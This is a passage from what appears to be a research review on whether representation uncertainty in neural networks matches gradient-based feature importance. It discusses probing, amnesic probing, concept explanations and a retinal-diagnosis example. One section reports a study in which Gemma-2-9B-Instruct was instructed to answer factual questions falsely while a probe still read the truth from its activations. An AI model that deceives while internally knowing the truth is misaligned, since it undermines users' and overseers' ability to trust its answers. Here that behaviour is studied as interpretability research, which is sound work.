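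The advantage is not consistent. For a larger network on the same photographs, ordinary entropy did worse than EViT at all seven pruning levels. On photographs of aircraft, with the smaller network and 30% of the patches kept each time, ordinary entropy reached 64.45% and EViT reached 76.96%. The best variant also differed between settings, and choosing it after seeing the results makes the method look better than it would be on new data.

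Aizawa and Igaue trained each network for another 100 rounds with the pruning in place, so it could adapt to the loss of the discarded patches. High accuracy after this training doesn't show that the original network made no use of them. Attention entropy also differs from assignment entropy because it measures how widely a patch gathers information. A patch on the person's coat could draw on only two other patches and still have a representation halfway between the "people" and "car bodies" clusters.

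### The missing direct comparison

A search of recent preprints found no study that correlates assignment entropy with gradient-based importance region by region. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but the search leaves the size and even the sign of the correlation in ordinary image networks unknown.

Several studies come close to comparing representation uncertainty with gradient-based importance. *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?* (2025) produces both saliency maps and pixel maps of uncertainty for networks that detect faked images, but traces the uncertainty back from the model's output. *EU-Nets* (2025) correlates two uncertainty maps with each other, and *VOICE* (2024) places a Grad-CAM map beside a map of that explanation's own uncertainty. Jeong and colleagues build their vacuity maps from saliency maps, so any correlation between the two would result largely from the formula.

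*An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation* (2025) compares a network's uncertainty about each pixel in brain tumour images with whether it labelled that pixel correctly. It computes a separate correlation for each image, then repeats the calculation using only pixels along the predicted tumour boundary. Using importance scores in place of the errors would give the missing comparison between uncertainty and feature importance.

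The patches from *Cluster Paths* would be a good way to test the central claim on a real encoder before moving to ordinary photographs, where nobody knows in advance which regions matter. A researcher could freeze a trained encoder, add a red, blue or purple patch at random to each photograph in a set of cats and dogs, and check that purple patches fall between the red and blue clusters. The researcher would then train two heads on the same features, one to predict the patch colour and the other to predict the animal. The entropies would be identical for both heads, but the patch should be important only for the colour head.

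The measurement itself could then proceed as follows:

1. Compute the assignment entropy at every position of the layer's own grid, for several values of *K* and *β* and several random seeds.
2. At the same layer, compute the gradient of the difference between two logits with respect to each feature vector. If the network simply averages a layer's vectors over all positions and applies one list of weights, use an earlier layer, because every position has the same gradient at the layer being averaged.
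3. Within each image, calculate the rank correlation between the two maps, and average it over images and over several independently trained networks.
4. Repeat this for positions along object outlines and for positions away from them.
5. Replace each region's vector with each of its two most probable centroids in turn, and record how much the output changes.

Computing the correlation separately within each image is better than pooling positions from all images, because differences between images can inflate the pooled correlation. This happened when Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared uncertainty with prediction error. Neighbouring positions also resemble each other, so a grid of 196 positions provides far fewer than 196 independent observations. The margin of error should therefore depend on the number of images and networks.

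The entropy and importance maps may also correlate because both tend to be bright in the middle of a photograph. A researcher can check this by pairing each entropy map with the importance map of a different image. If the average correlation is 0.30 for matching maps and 0.25 for mismatched ones, most of the correlation comes from the typical layout of photographs.

Step 5 is necessary because gradient maps can miss influential regions. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) hid the five highest-scoring patches in each image and measured the network's confidence in the correct class. For a network trained with labels, confidence fell by an average of 0.06 when Grad-CAM scored the patches and 0.11 when the paper's own measure of influence scored them. A weak correlation between entropy and Grad-CAM could therefore mean that ambiguous regions have little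 influence, or that some are influential and Grad-CAM missed them.

On a grid of 196 positions, step 5 runs the head 392 times per image without rerunning the encoder. The researcher could then compare the entropy with both the gradient and the measured change in output. If entropy correlates with the gradient but not with the measured change, the network resembles head 3 in the earlier example, where the gradient was large but switching between the clusters had no effect.

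## Information that a network encodes but does not use

The region-by-region comparison is missing for images, but many experiments on language models have tested half of the disagreement in another way, by examining whether a network relies on information that its feature vectors clearly contain.

### What a probe can read

The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's feature vectors while the network stays fixed. To test for parts of speech, they collect the vectors of many words, label each word with its part of speech, train the probe on some of the words and test it on the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information present in network activations.

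Training and scoring a probe do not involve the head, so the probe's accuracy cannot show whether the output depends on the property. In the two-region example, a probe could separate people from car bodies perfectly using the first coordinate of each vector, even though head 3 gives that coordinate a weight of zero. Earlier work found that probes can beat chance even on linguistically meaningless labels.

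Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call extractability a necessary but not sufficient condition for use. The head cannot use a property that no classifier can read from the vectors, but it may not use one that a probe can read either. They call an encoding functional if the network uses it and spurious if it does not. They found both kinds in BERT, a language model that predicts hidden words from the words around them. BERT had to choose between "goes" and "go" in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies". It represents singular and plural in different directions for nouns and for verbs. Erasing the nouns' directions from the noun's vector made BERT's choices worse, but erasing the verbs' directions from the same vector did not.

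### Removing what the probe reads

That test used a method from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. It removes a property from the feature vectors and measures how the network's behaviour changes:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove the direction that the probe reads. If the probe has the weights **θ**, replace each vector **h** by **h** − (**θ** · **h** / |**θ**|²) **θ**. With **θ** = (1, 0), for example, the vector (2, 1) becomes (0, 1).
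3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors, remove its direction too, and repeat until a probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the changed vectors to the rest of the network and measure its accuracy on its own task.
5. Do the same after removing an equal number of random directions, because any change to the vectors may do some harm.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's last layer, where each word's vector has 768 numbers. BERT's input included the words it had to predict, so it predicted about 94% of them correctly before any removal. All columns except the fourth are percentages.

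| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
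| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last two rows show information that the network represents but does not need at this point. A probe found phrase boundaries far better than guessing would, yet removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. When the words were hidden, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, so BERT may use the boundaries slightly in that case. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT processes them in earlier layers. With hidden words, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy most at the sixth of the twelve layers.

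Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy and importance are not correlated across the six properties. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only six properties a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Whatever the correlation, the phrase boundaries show that a property can have high probe accuracy but little importance.

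### Removing too much or too little

One objection is that erasing a property also damages other information. Removing 738 of a vector's 768 directions leaves almost nothing of it, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much harm as removing the 738 chosen to erase the property. To check for this damage, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained the layer that follows. Accuracy recovered to at least 92% for five properties but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so erasing the relations had also removed other information.

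Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment for the first three properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found a much smaller effect. With the original method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the properties. They then used mean projection, which removes one direction per label, the difference between the average vector for that label and the average for all others. For grammatical relations, this meant removing 41 directions instead of 779. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. LEACE, a method that provably removes everything a linear probe could read, reduced accuracy to 86.8%. BERT's last layer therefore does use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by roughly 7 to 15 points instead of the original 87. Dobrzeniecka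 and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the test for phrase boundaries.

The opposite objection is that removal may leave copies of the information behind. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, because those layers could reconstruct most of it. Copies can also exist at other positions. When Lasri and colleagues prevented the hidden verb's position from drawing directly on the noun, accuracy fell by about 10 points. It fell by up to about 40 when they did the same for every position. Much of the information about number had therefore reached the verb through other words.

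A removal should therefore be complete, erasing all information about the property, and selective, leaving everything else intact. If it is incomplete, the network may still rely on the information that remains, so the property can look unused when it isn't. An unselective removal can make a property look important when the drop in performance comes from losing other information. Claims that a network ignores a property depend mainly on the removal being complete.

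In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure both requirements, completeness and selectivity, with separate validation probes trained on other data. For a property with two values, let *p* be the probability that the validation probe gives to one of them after the intervention. The completeness of a removal is 1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|, which is 1 when the probe gives both values equal probability and 0 when it gives one of them a probability of 1. Selectivity is high if the probe for another property gives the same output as before the intervention.

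They tested six methods on BERT's choice of singular or plural verbs. In the last layer, the removal method from *Amnesic Probing* had a selectivity of 0.78 and a completeness of 0.33, which means that the validation probe still assigned one value a probability of about 0.83 on average. AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers, but instead of deleting the property it pushes the vector to the opposite value, for instance from singular to plural. Its completeness was 1.00 and its selectivity 0.72, and at most settings BERT then chose the wrong verb form nearly every time.

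Removal may score low partly because of how the validation probe was trained. English subjects are either singular or plural, so the probe's training data included no vectors without grammatical number. Canby and colleagues see this as a problem with deletion itself. Replacing a region's vector with a different cluster's centroid is closer to AlterRep, since the centroid at least represents vectors that the encoder produces.

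### Probe features and behavioural features in a language model

Recent work breaks a probe's direction into parts to see which affect the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers about whether factual statements were true. A linear probe on layer 20 still separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

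They split the layer's vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. This dictionary had 16,384 directions, which they call features, and each feature has an activation that measures how strongly it is present. They ranked the features in two ways. The probe ranking orders features by how closely their directions line up with the probe's weights. The gradient ranking orders them by the average size of the derivative of the model's output (the "True" logit minus the "False" logit) with respect to each feature's activation.

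The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 features on the probe's list were outside the gradient's top 100. Across all features, the rank correlation was 0.10. Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer changed between "True" and "False". They also measured how much the probe's output changed relative to its original size.

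| Features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe, counting activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the top features in the probe ranking changed the probe's output three times as much as removing the shared features did, but changed only half as many of the model's answers. A feature can therefore have a large effect on a probe's output and a much smaller effect on the model's behavior.

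The first row limits that conclusion. Tiwari and colleagues selected those features by their contribution to the probe, taking activation into account, and removing them changed the most answers. Removing the probe's whole direction changed about as many (18.1%). The probe therefore detects information the model does use, and much of the mismatch arises because the probe ranking doesn't account for how active each feature is.

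The gradient ranking did no better than the probe ranking, probably partly for the same reason, since a plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, not how much the feature contributes to it. A test that compared a probe only with gradients would have used an unreliable measure of importance.

The study mainly covers one model, one layer and one task. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% of answers changed for shared features versus 8.5% for features that only the probe ranked highly. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. In a run with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False".

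Other 2026 studies find a similar gap between what a network encodes and what it uses, to varying degrees. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value in 73.9% of trials where the model had picked a wrong one, compared with about 2% expected by chance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could read a concept's parent category in all four models tested. Changing the directions involved often had little effect on the words Qwen3 14B predicted, but it clearly affected the predictions of two Llama models.

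Models that answer questions about images can also encode information they do not use. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied three such models on twelve benchmarks. The visual evidence for the correct answer was readable in intermediate layers but had little effect on the output until the final layers. Zhou, Zhang and Wang also found that many answers stayed the same, and still counted as correct, however much they blurred the image. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) separates errors in which the visual evidence is missing from errors in which the model fails to use it, and identifies use of the evidence as the main bottleneck.

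### Simple and complex features in an image classifier

In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) measured how the importance of a feature in ordinary image classifiers relates to how hard it is to compute. They extracted 10,000 features, again as directions, from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Many of them respond to parts of people, although ImageNet has no general class for humans, so an encoder can evidently learn to represent people without a label for them. This weakens the explanation that an ImageNet network separates the person from the car because people are among its classes.

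To measure complexity, they trained linear probes at successive layers to predict each feature's final value. For a feature with a variance of 1, the complexity is

*K* = 1 − average over layers of *R*²,

where *R*² is the share of the feature's variance that the probe predicts. A colour that probes can read from the first layers on has a *K* near 0, and an insect's legs, which become readable only near the end, have a high *K*. Importance is the average size of gradient times input, which is exact here because the logit is a weighted sum of the features.

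After the first round of training, complexity and importance showed no clear relation. After 90 rounds, the more complex features tended to be less important. All of these features are in the same layer, so the network computes many complex features that individually contribute little to its decisions. Accuracy still fell noticeably when Fel, Béthune and colleagues removed the most complex ones step by step, so these features do matter together.

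They also added random noise to 2,000 images and found that complex features varied more than simple ones. Variation under noise is a form of representation uncertainty, so the two results together are weak evidence that less certain features are less important, as we would expect if networks learn to avoid noisy inputs. But they do not report the correlation between variation and importance, and it does not follow from the other two. If complexity had a correlation of 0.5 with variation and −0.5 with importance, the third correlation could be anything from −1 to 0.5.

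### One encoder and three tasks

Comparing heads on a single encoder tests the claim more directly. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe its patch vectors with 32,000 concepts, of which eight are active in each patch. They then analysed linear heads for naming the object, outlining objects, and estimating the distance to each point.

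If a vector is a sum of concepts, **a** = Σₖ *z*ₖ **d**ₖ, a linear head with the weights **w** computes **w** · **a** = Σₖ *z*ₖ (**w** · **d**ₖ). The importance of concept *k* is therefore

average of *z*ₖ × (**w** · **d**ₖ).

The activations *z*ₖ and the directions **d**ₖ come from the encoder and its dictionary, so they are the same for all three tasks. Only **w** differs, as in the head-swapping argument.

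The three heads relied on different concepts, which often overlapped little. The head that names objects used a broad range, probably in part because it has many more outputs. The 50 most important concepts for the head that outlines objects all followed contours. The head that estimates distance relied on perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture. A concept for the edge of a rabbit's ear could therefore be clear in the encoder and matter greatly for outlining the rabbit but hardly at all for estimating its distance.

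These scores are calculated with a formula rather than by removing concepts. For linear heads, the formula is exact for the part of the vectors that the dictionary captures, but the dictionary leaves up to 12% of the variance in the vectors unexplained. The study compares importance averaged over many images, so it does not provide importance maps for individual images.

A map of where a concept is active can mislead. Fel, Wang and colleagues found that for several classes, one of the three most important concepts was active everywhere except on the object, but only if the object was in the picture. With a rabbit on a lawn, this "Elsewhere" concept is active on the grass, and it disappears when the rabbit is masked. A viewer might conclude that the network relies on the grass, although the evidence comes from the rabbit. The researchers suggest that spreading evidence this way may help the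 network when something hides part of the object.

### From a dataset to a single region

A probe's accuracy is an average over a dataset, so it doesn't determine the assignment entropy of any one region. Suppose a probe separates people from car bodies, and its probabilities are well calibrated. If it assigns 99% probability to one class in 90 regions and 50% to each class in another 10, its accuracy will be about 94%. Its accuracy will be the same if it assigns 94% to one class in all 100 regions. In the first case, the entropy is 0.08 bits in ninety regions and 1 bit in the other ten. In the second, it is 0.33 bits in every region.

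The two measures are still related because, with two clusters, the assignment logit is a linear function of the feature vector, like the logit of a linear probe. The probe learns its weights from human-supplied labels, while the assignment's weights come from the centroids and *β*. A researcher could therefore map the entropy of a probe's output region by region, but the probing studies described here report accuracies or other averages. They also concern properties that a probe can decode well, so they provide no evidence about ambiguous regions that strongly affect the output.

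The results of Lasri and colleagues do support a conclusion about single tokens. The researchers applied a linear probe to each noun's vector and found that the average remaining uncertainty about its number (singular or plural) was close to zero in every layer of BERT. Since this uncertainty cannot be negative, an average near zero means that number was clear for nearly every individual noun. Yet erasing number from the noun's vector harmed the choice of verb only up to the eighth layer. By then BERT had passed the information on to the verb's position, where it makes the prediction. In the last four layers, the noun's vector still clearly encodes number, but the choice between "goes" and "go" no longer depends on the number information in that vector.

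## Using either map as an explanation

A doctor who uses a network to read medical images needs to know whether its answer depends on signs of disease. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, warn about unfaithful explanations, which misrepresent how a model behaves on a particular input. Such an explanation could lead the doctor to rely on a diagnosis for the wrong reasons. Entropy maps and importance maps can both have this effect if the doctor infers more from them than they support.

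Suppose a network gives a photograph of a retina a high score for "diabetic eye disease". The disease can cause yellow deposits and small bleeds, which look like dark spots. The table lists one region for each combination of the two maps.

| Region | What we may conclude | What we may not conclude | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous and important: a blurred dark spot beside a blood vessel | Its vector lies between clusters, and the score is sensitive to it | The score depends on whether the spot is a bleed or part of the vessel | Move the vector to each of the two centroids |
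| Ambiguous and unimportant: a shadow near the edge | Its vector lies between clusters, and small changes to it hardly affect the score | Resolving the ambiguity would leave the score unchanged | Make a large change, by removing the shadow or moving its vector |
| Clear and important: a yellow deposit | Its vector fits one cluster best, and the score is sensitive to it | The network recognises the deposit as a sign of disease | Look at what else the cluster contains, then remove the deposit |
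| Clear and unimportant: the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye | Its vector fits one cluster best, and small changes to it hardly affect the score | The network ignores the disc | Remove the disc, alone and together with regions that may carry the same evidence |

The yellow deposit is the easiest to over-interpret, because both maps seem to confirm that the network has found a sign of disease. But the deposit's cluster might contain every small bright area, including reflections of the camera's flash, and a reflection could then raise the score as much as a deposit does.

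The cutoffs for "ambiguous" and "important" should come from other photographs, not from each map's own maximum.

### Testing what the maps suggest

Four tests can check these conclusions without changing the trained encoder:

1. Cluster the feature vectors again with other random seeds and other values of *K*.
2. Remove the region from the photograph and record how the score changes.
3. Move the region's feature vector to its nearest centroid and then to its second-nearest, and record the score each time.
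4. Replace the head with a retrained or random one, and compute both maps again. Only the importance map should change.

If the dark spot has high entropy after reclustering with every seed, its ambiguity does not come from one unlucky starting point. When *K* changes, comparing which clusters the spot falls between is more useful than comparing entropies. The spot may fall between "bleed" and "vessel" with 5 clusters but between two kinds of vessel with 20, which has a different medical meaning. A small *K* can also hide a distinction that the encoder makes. Boubekki and colleagues found that a motorbike's grey tank and some grey chairs in one photograph were in different clusters once *K* reached 10.

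A test that removes the region needs a random removal for comparison, as amnesic probing does. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares removing the most important concepts with removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts that also contributed to the prediction. For the retinal image, the researcher could remove patches of the same size and shape from elsewhere in the image.

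Removal also tests only one meaning of "important". Suppose the probability of disease starts at 0.1, rises by 0.5 if at least one of two yellow deposits is visible, and rises by 0.3 if the dark spot is visible. When all three are visible, the probability is 0.9.

| Region | Probability after removing only this region | Probability with only this region visible |
|---|---|---|
| One yellow deposit | 0.9 | 0.6 |
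| Dark spot | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The first measure ranks the dark spot above the deposit, and the second reverses that order. Shanklin and colleagues show that standard versions of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that an explanation must first specify its claim. Saying that the prediction depends on a region is different from saying that the region is enough to support the prediction, and each claim needs its own test.

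To measure the effect of moving the region's vector from one cluster to the other, the researcher needs the score at both centroids, because the original vector usually lies at neither. Suppose the disease logit is 1.5 for the original photograph, 2.1 with the spot's vector at the "bleed" centroid and 0.4 with it at the "vessel" centroid. Switching clusters then changes the logit by 1.7. Comparing only the original with the second-nearest centroid, "vessel", would give 1.1, because the original vector is already part of the way from "bleed" to "vessel".

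The centroids must have the same form as the vectors the head receives. NAVE's centroids do not, because the method rescales the vectors and joins those from several layers. To fix this, a researcher can keep NAVE's cluster labels and average the original vectors of one layer within each cluster.

Replacing a region's content can have a large effect even when removing it does not. Doumanoglou and colleagues edited the features of a photograph that a network had labelled "driveway" with 69% confidence. Removing the concept "building" only raised the confidence to 70.4%, but replacing it with "airplane" changed the label to "runway", with 57% confidence. Someone who ran only the removal test might have concluded that the region's content hardly mattered.

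The researcher could train a new head to tell left eyes from right eyes, which differ in the position of the optic disc. The disc should then become important, and every entropy should stay exactly the same. If the entropies change, something has altered the encoder. A common cause is a normalisation layer that updates its running averages during training even when its weights are fixed.

A random head is quicker to test, but the retrained head is more informative, because with a random head there is no reason to expect any particular region to become important.

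### How masking can mislead

Covering the dark spot with a black square is the simplest way to remove it, but a network that responds to dark spots may respond even more strongly to the square. The disease score could then rise even though real evidence of disease was removed. A grey square avoids this problem but still adds sharp edges that real retinas don't have.

Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and training constrains the network's outputs mainly in that part. The score for a masked photograph can therefore reflect the unfamiliarity of the input as well as the loss of the masked region.

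For this reason, Kumar and Ahuja argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that removal tests are too unreliable to measure faithfulness. They add that a replacement value must delete the whole concept without affecting any other, and that common choices such as zero do not guarantee this. They also cite earlier work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features in realistic ones.

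Filling the gap with plausible retinal tissue keeps the photograph closer to the training data. Averaging the score over many plausible fillings is better, but it requires a good model of what retinas look like and a lot of computation. If the score changes in the same direction with several different fillings, the change is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them.

Moving a feature vector to a centroid avoids artificial pixels, but the head still receives a combination of vectors that the encoder might never produce, because the neighbouring vectors contain traces of the original spot. The centroid is also an average and may not resemble any single vector. A researcher can repeat the test with a real vector from near the centroid and replace the neighbouring vectors too.

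These problems are a reason to compare several interventions rather than to abandon them and rely on the gradient alone.

### Weighting ambiguity by its effect on the output

One way to combine the maps is to weight each region's ambiguity by how much resolving it would change the score. The variance formula from earlier does this by multiplying *p*₁*p*₂ by the squared difference between the outputs at the two centroids. The values below are for three regions of the retina.

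| Region | Cluster probabilities | Entropy | Logits at the two centroids | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark spot | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.97 bits | 2.1 and 0.4 | 0.69 |
| Shadow | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 bit | 2.0 and 1.9 | 0.0025 |
| Yellow deposit | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 bits | 2.0 and 0.5 | 0.02 |

The shadow has the highest entropy, but resolving its ambiguity would hardly change the score. The deposit has a large effect on the score, but there is little doubt about its cluster. The dark spot ranks first because it is ambiguous and resolving that ambiguity could change the score, so a doctor with time to check only one region should start there.

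Multiplying the two heatmaps would be easier but would also highlight regions like A with head 3, where switching clusters has no effect.

The variance still depends on *β* through the cluster probabilities, so the difference in logits, which does not depend on *β*, is worth reporting next to it. For the dark spot, the difference would still be 1.7 even if another *β* made the assignment look almost certain.

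### Using uncertainty to choose or reject an explanation

A doctor might also want to know whether to trust an importance map at all. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose using the uncertainty of the prediction to decide which explanation to show:

- If the epistemic uncertainty is high, reject the explanation and tell the user that the model lacks training for this input.
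- If the epistemic uncertainty is low but the aleatoric uncertainty is high, show a counterfactual, which is a similar input that leads to a different answer.
- If both are low, show the importance of each feature.

A retina photographed with an unfamiliar type of camera might fall under the first rule. The doctor would see a similar photograph from a healthy patient for a borderline case, and an importance map for a clear case. The reasoning is that a borderline input lies close to inputs of another class, so a small change is enough to show the difference. Its importance scores may also be unstable.

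Zhu and colleagues tested both expectations on ten tabular datasets, using three measures of uncertainty. They used the nearest training example with a different label as the counterfactual. Higher aleatoric uncertainty was associated with a closer counterfactual in 28 of the 30 combinations of dataset and measure.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. The measure with the strongest correlations, between −0.45 and −0.89, estimates uncertainty from the labels of an input's nearest neighbours. When those labels are mixed, the estimate is high and an example with a different label is bound to be close.

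The result for importance scores is less circular. Zhu and colleagues changed each input slightly and measured how much its SHAP scores changed. SHAP uses ideas from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. Higher aleatoric uncertainty was associated with less stable scores in 27 of the 30 combinations, and the number rose to 29 after they rejected the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty. The effect did not always get larger, though, and one correlation on a dataset of iris flowers fell from 0.56 to 0.17.

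The evidence for rejecting explanations is weaker. Zhu and colleagues illustrate rejection with the most uncertain case from each of two datasets. One is a glass sample with unusual measurements, and the other is an image from a set of handwritten digits. Both are plausible cases for rejection, but they don't show how often the rule would reject a good explanation or keep a bad one. The researchers also didn't test whether people make better decisions with the chosen explanations.

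For retinal photographs, the main limitation is that each uncertainty score describes the whole image. A photograph with one clear deposit and one ambiguous dark spot could get a confident prediction, so the doctor would see an importance map with no warning that the spot is ambiguous.

A researcher could adapt one of the three measures to regions. This measure compares the input's features with a centroid for each class. The entropy of the resulting probabilities measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the distance to the nearest centroid measures epistemic uncertainty. The researcher could replace the classes with clusters of region vectors, then withhold an interpretation of any region far from every centroid. If a region is near two centroids and could belong to either cluster, the researcher could show the output at both centroids. Zhu and colleagues did not test this version.

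### Learning concepts whose ambiguity matches the prediction

A 2026 method by Doumanoglou and colleagues changes the concepts instead of combining finished maps. It uses a training term, which they call uncertainty region alignment, to link ambiguous concepts to uncertain predictions.

Each concept has a detector with weights **w***ᵢ* and a threshold *bᵢ*. For a patch with the feature vector **x**, the detector is undecided when **w***ᵢ* · **x** = *bᵢ*. If the matrix **W** contains the weights of all the detectors as columns, and **b** contains the thresholds, the smallest shift that makes every detector undecided gives

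**x**′ = **x** − (**W**ᵀ)⁺(**W**ᵀ**x** − **b**).

The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which generalises the inverse to matrices that have none. The method shifts all the patches of an image in this way, passes them through the rest of the network and computes the entropy of the predicted class probabilities. The loss is

*L* = −average entropy of the prediction for the shifted images.

A lower loss means the network is less certain about the shifted images. Training changes the detectors but not the network. The full objective adds a term that favours assigning each patch to few concepts. It also limits other losses, for example to prevent one concept from covering nearly every patch.

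A second version allows shifts only along the concepts' encoding directions, which are the directions that add more of a concept to a vector. Suppose a detector has the weights (1, 0) and the threshold 1, and a patch has the vector (3, 2). The smallest shift that leaves the detector undecided moves the vector to (1, 2). If the encoding direction is (1, 1), the second version instead moves it to (1, 0), where the detector is also undecided.

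The network's prediction can still differ between them. If the difference between its two logits is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, the prediction has an entropy of 0.53 bits at (1, 2) and 1 bit at (1, 0). The second version therefore takes into account what else changes when the network encodes more or less of a concept.

Doumanoglou and colleagues compared both versions against training without the alignment loss. The table gives the number of concepts whose encoding directions had a statistically significant influence on at least one class.

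| Network | Concepts learned | No alignment | Smallest shift | Shift along encoding directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 448 | 291 | 264 | 304 |
| EfficientNet | 1,120 | 93 | 107 | 673 |
| ResNet50 | 1,792 | 370 | 393 | 1,353 |

The smallest-shift version had little effect on influence and reduced it for ResNet18, but it increased a score for the variety of recognisable concepts by 11% for both ResNets and 3% for EfficientNet. Only the version with shifts along the encoding directions produced large gains in influence. That version also adds a loss that makes each detector insensitive to the other concepts' encoding directions, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the alignment.

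Directions chosen in other ways can score higher for influence on the output. This score measures how consistently a direction raises or lowers a class's probability, not by how much. On ResNet18, principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which the features vary most, scored 0.73, while the two aligned versions scored 0.59 and 0.61 with the same number of directions. But the aligned concepts were much easier to recognise.

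### Whether the agreement is found or imposed

The loss directly rewards uncertain predictions for ambiguous concepts, so finding the two together after training is not evidence for Doumanoglou and colleagues' hypothesis that they generally occur together.

The agreement also concerns a very unusual kind of ambiguity, because the loss uses patches for which all 448 concept detectors on ResNet18 are uncertain at once. Real photographs are unlikely to contain such patches. The average patch belongs to about 1.3 of the 448 concepts, so an ordinary ambiguous patch might leave two detectors uncertain while the other 446 clearly indicate that their concepts are absent.

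The requirement is even weaker when there are as many concepts as coordinates. Doumanoglou and colleagues also learned sets of 512 concepts for ResNet18, whose vectors have 512 coordinates. If the 512 detectors are independent, only one vector leaves them all undecided. The shift then moves every patch of every photograph to that vector, so the loss depends on the network's prediction for a single artificial input. With 448 independent detectors, the shifted vectors can still differ, but only in 64 dimensions.

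The result is still partly a discovery about the network, because the network's weights stay fixed and the method can only select places where the network is already uncertain.

An experiment by Doumanoglou and colleagues provides independent evidence. They trained a small network to name chess pieces, using training data in which half of the rook images had the word "rook" added as a watermark. The network classified 93% of clean test images correctly, but only 34% when all of them had the watermark. One of six learned detectors located the watermark.

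When they subtracted the watermark's encoding direction wherever the detector found it, accuracy on the watermarked images rose to 65%, while accuracy on clean images fell by only one point. Subtracting the detector's own weights made no difference, and neither did subtracting a random direction in nine of ten trials. The method had therefore found a direction the network used, but the experiment does not show that the alignment loss was necessary to find it.

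The method imposes agreement at an artificial point, though some of the concepts it finds are real. To test the hypothesis, a researcher could check whether predictions are less certain for new photographs in which one detector's output is borderline than for similar photographs in which it is clear. Repeating this with concepts learned without the alignment loss would show whether the agreement depends on that loss.

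### Must an explanation reproduce the output?

Researchers disagree about whether a map of the encoder alone counts as an explanation. Boubekki and colleagues defend NAVE as an explanation of the encoder. Its maps show the information available to a classifier, which is useful when the encoder has no head yet. For example, a hospital choosing between two encoders could check which one separates bleeds from vessels before training a classifier to diagnose disease.

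Kumar and Ahuja require more of a concept-based explanation. They argue that a person should be able to get from the concepts to the model's output by a simple calculation. Their measure therefore predicts each class's logit as a weighted sum,

predicted logit for class *i* = Σₖ *α*ᵢₖ *c*ₖ,

where *c*ₖ is the strength of concept *k* and *α*ᵢₖ is its stated importance for the class. The smaller the difference between the predicted and actual outputs across all classes, the more faithful the explanation. A cluster map without importance scores cannot be tested in this way because it provides no values for *α*.

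Kumar and Ahuja first checked their measure on explanations of known quality. They took a perfect explanation from the weights of a network's last layer, then replaced its importance scores with random ones. An earlier measure still gave a perfect result because it doesn't use the scores. The new measure gave an error of 0.86 on a scale where 0 means identical class probabilities and 1 means no overlap. But the weighted sum still gave the same top class as the network for 97.5% of the images, so agreement on the top class is a poor test of faithfulness.

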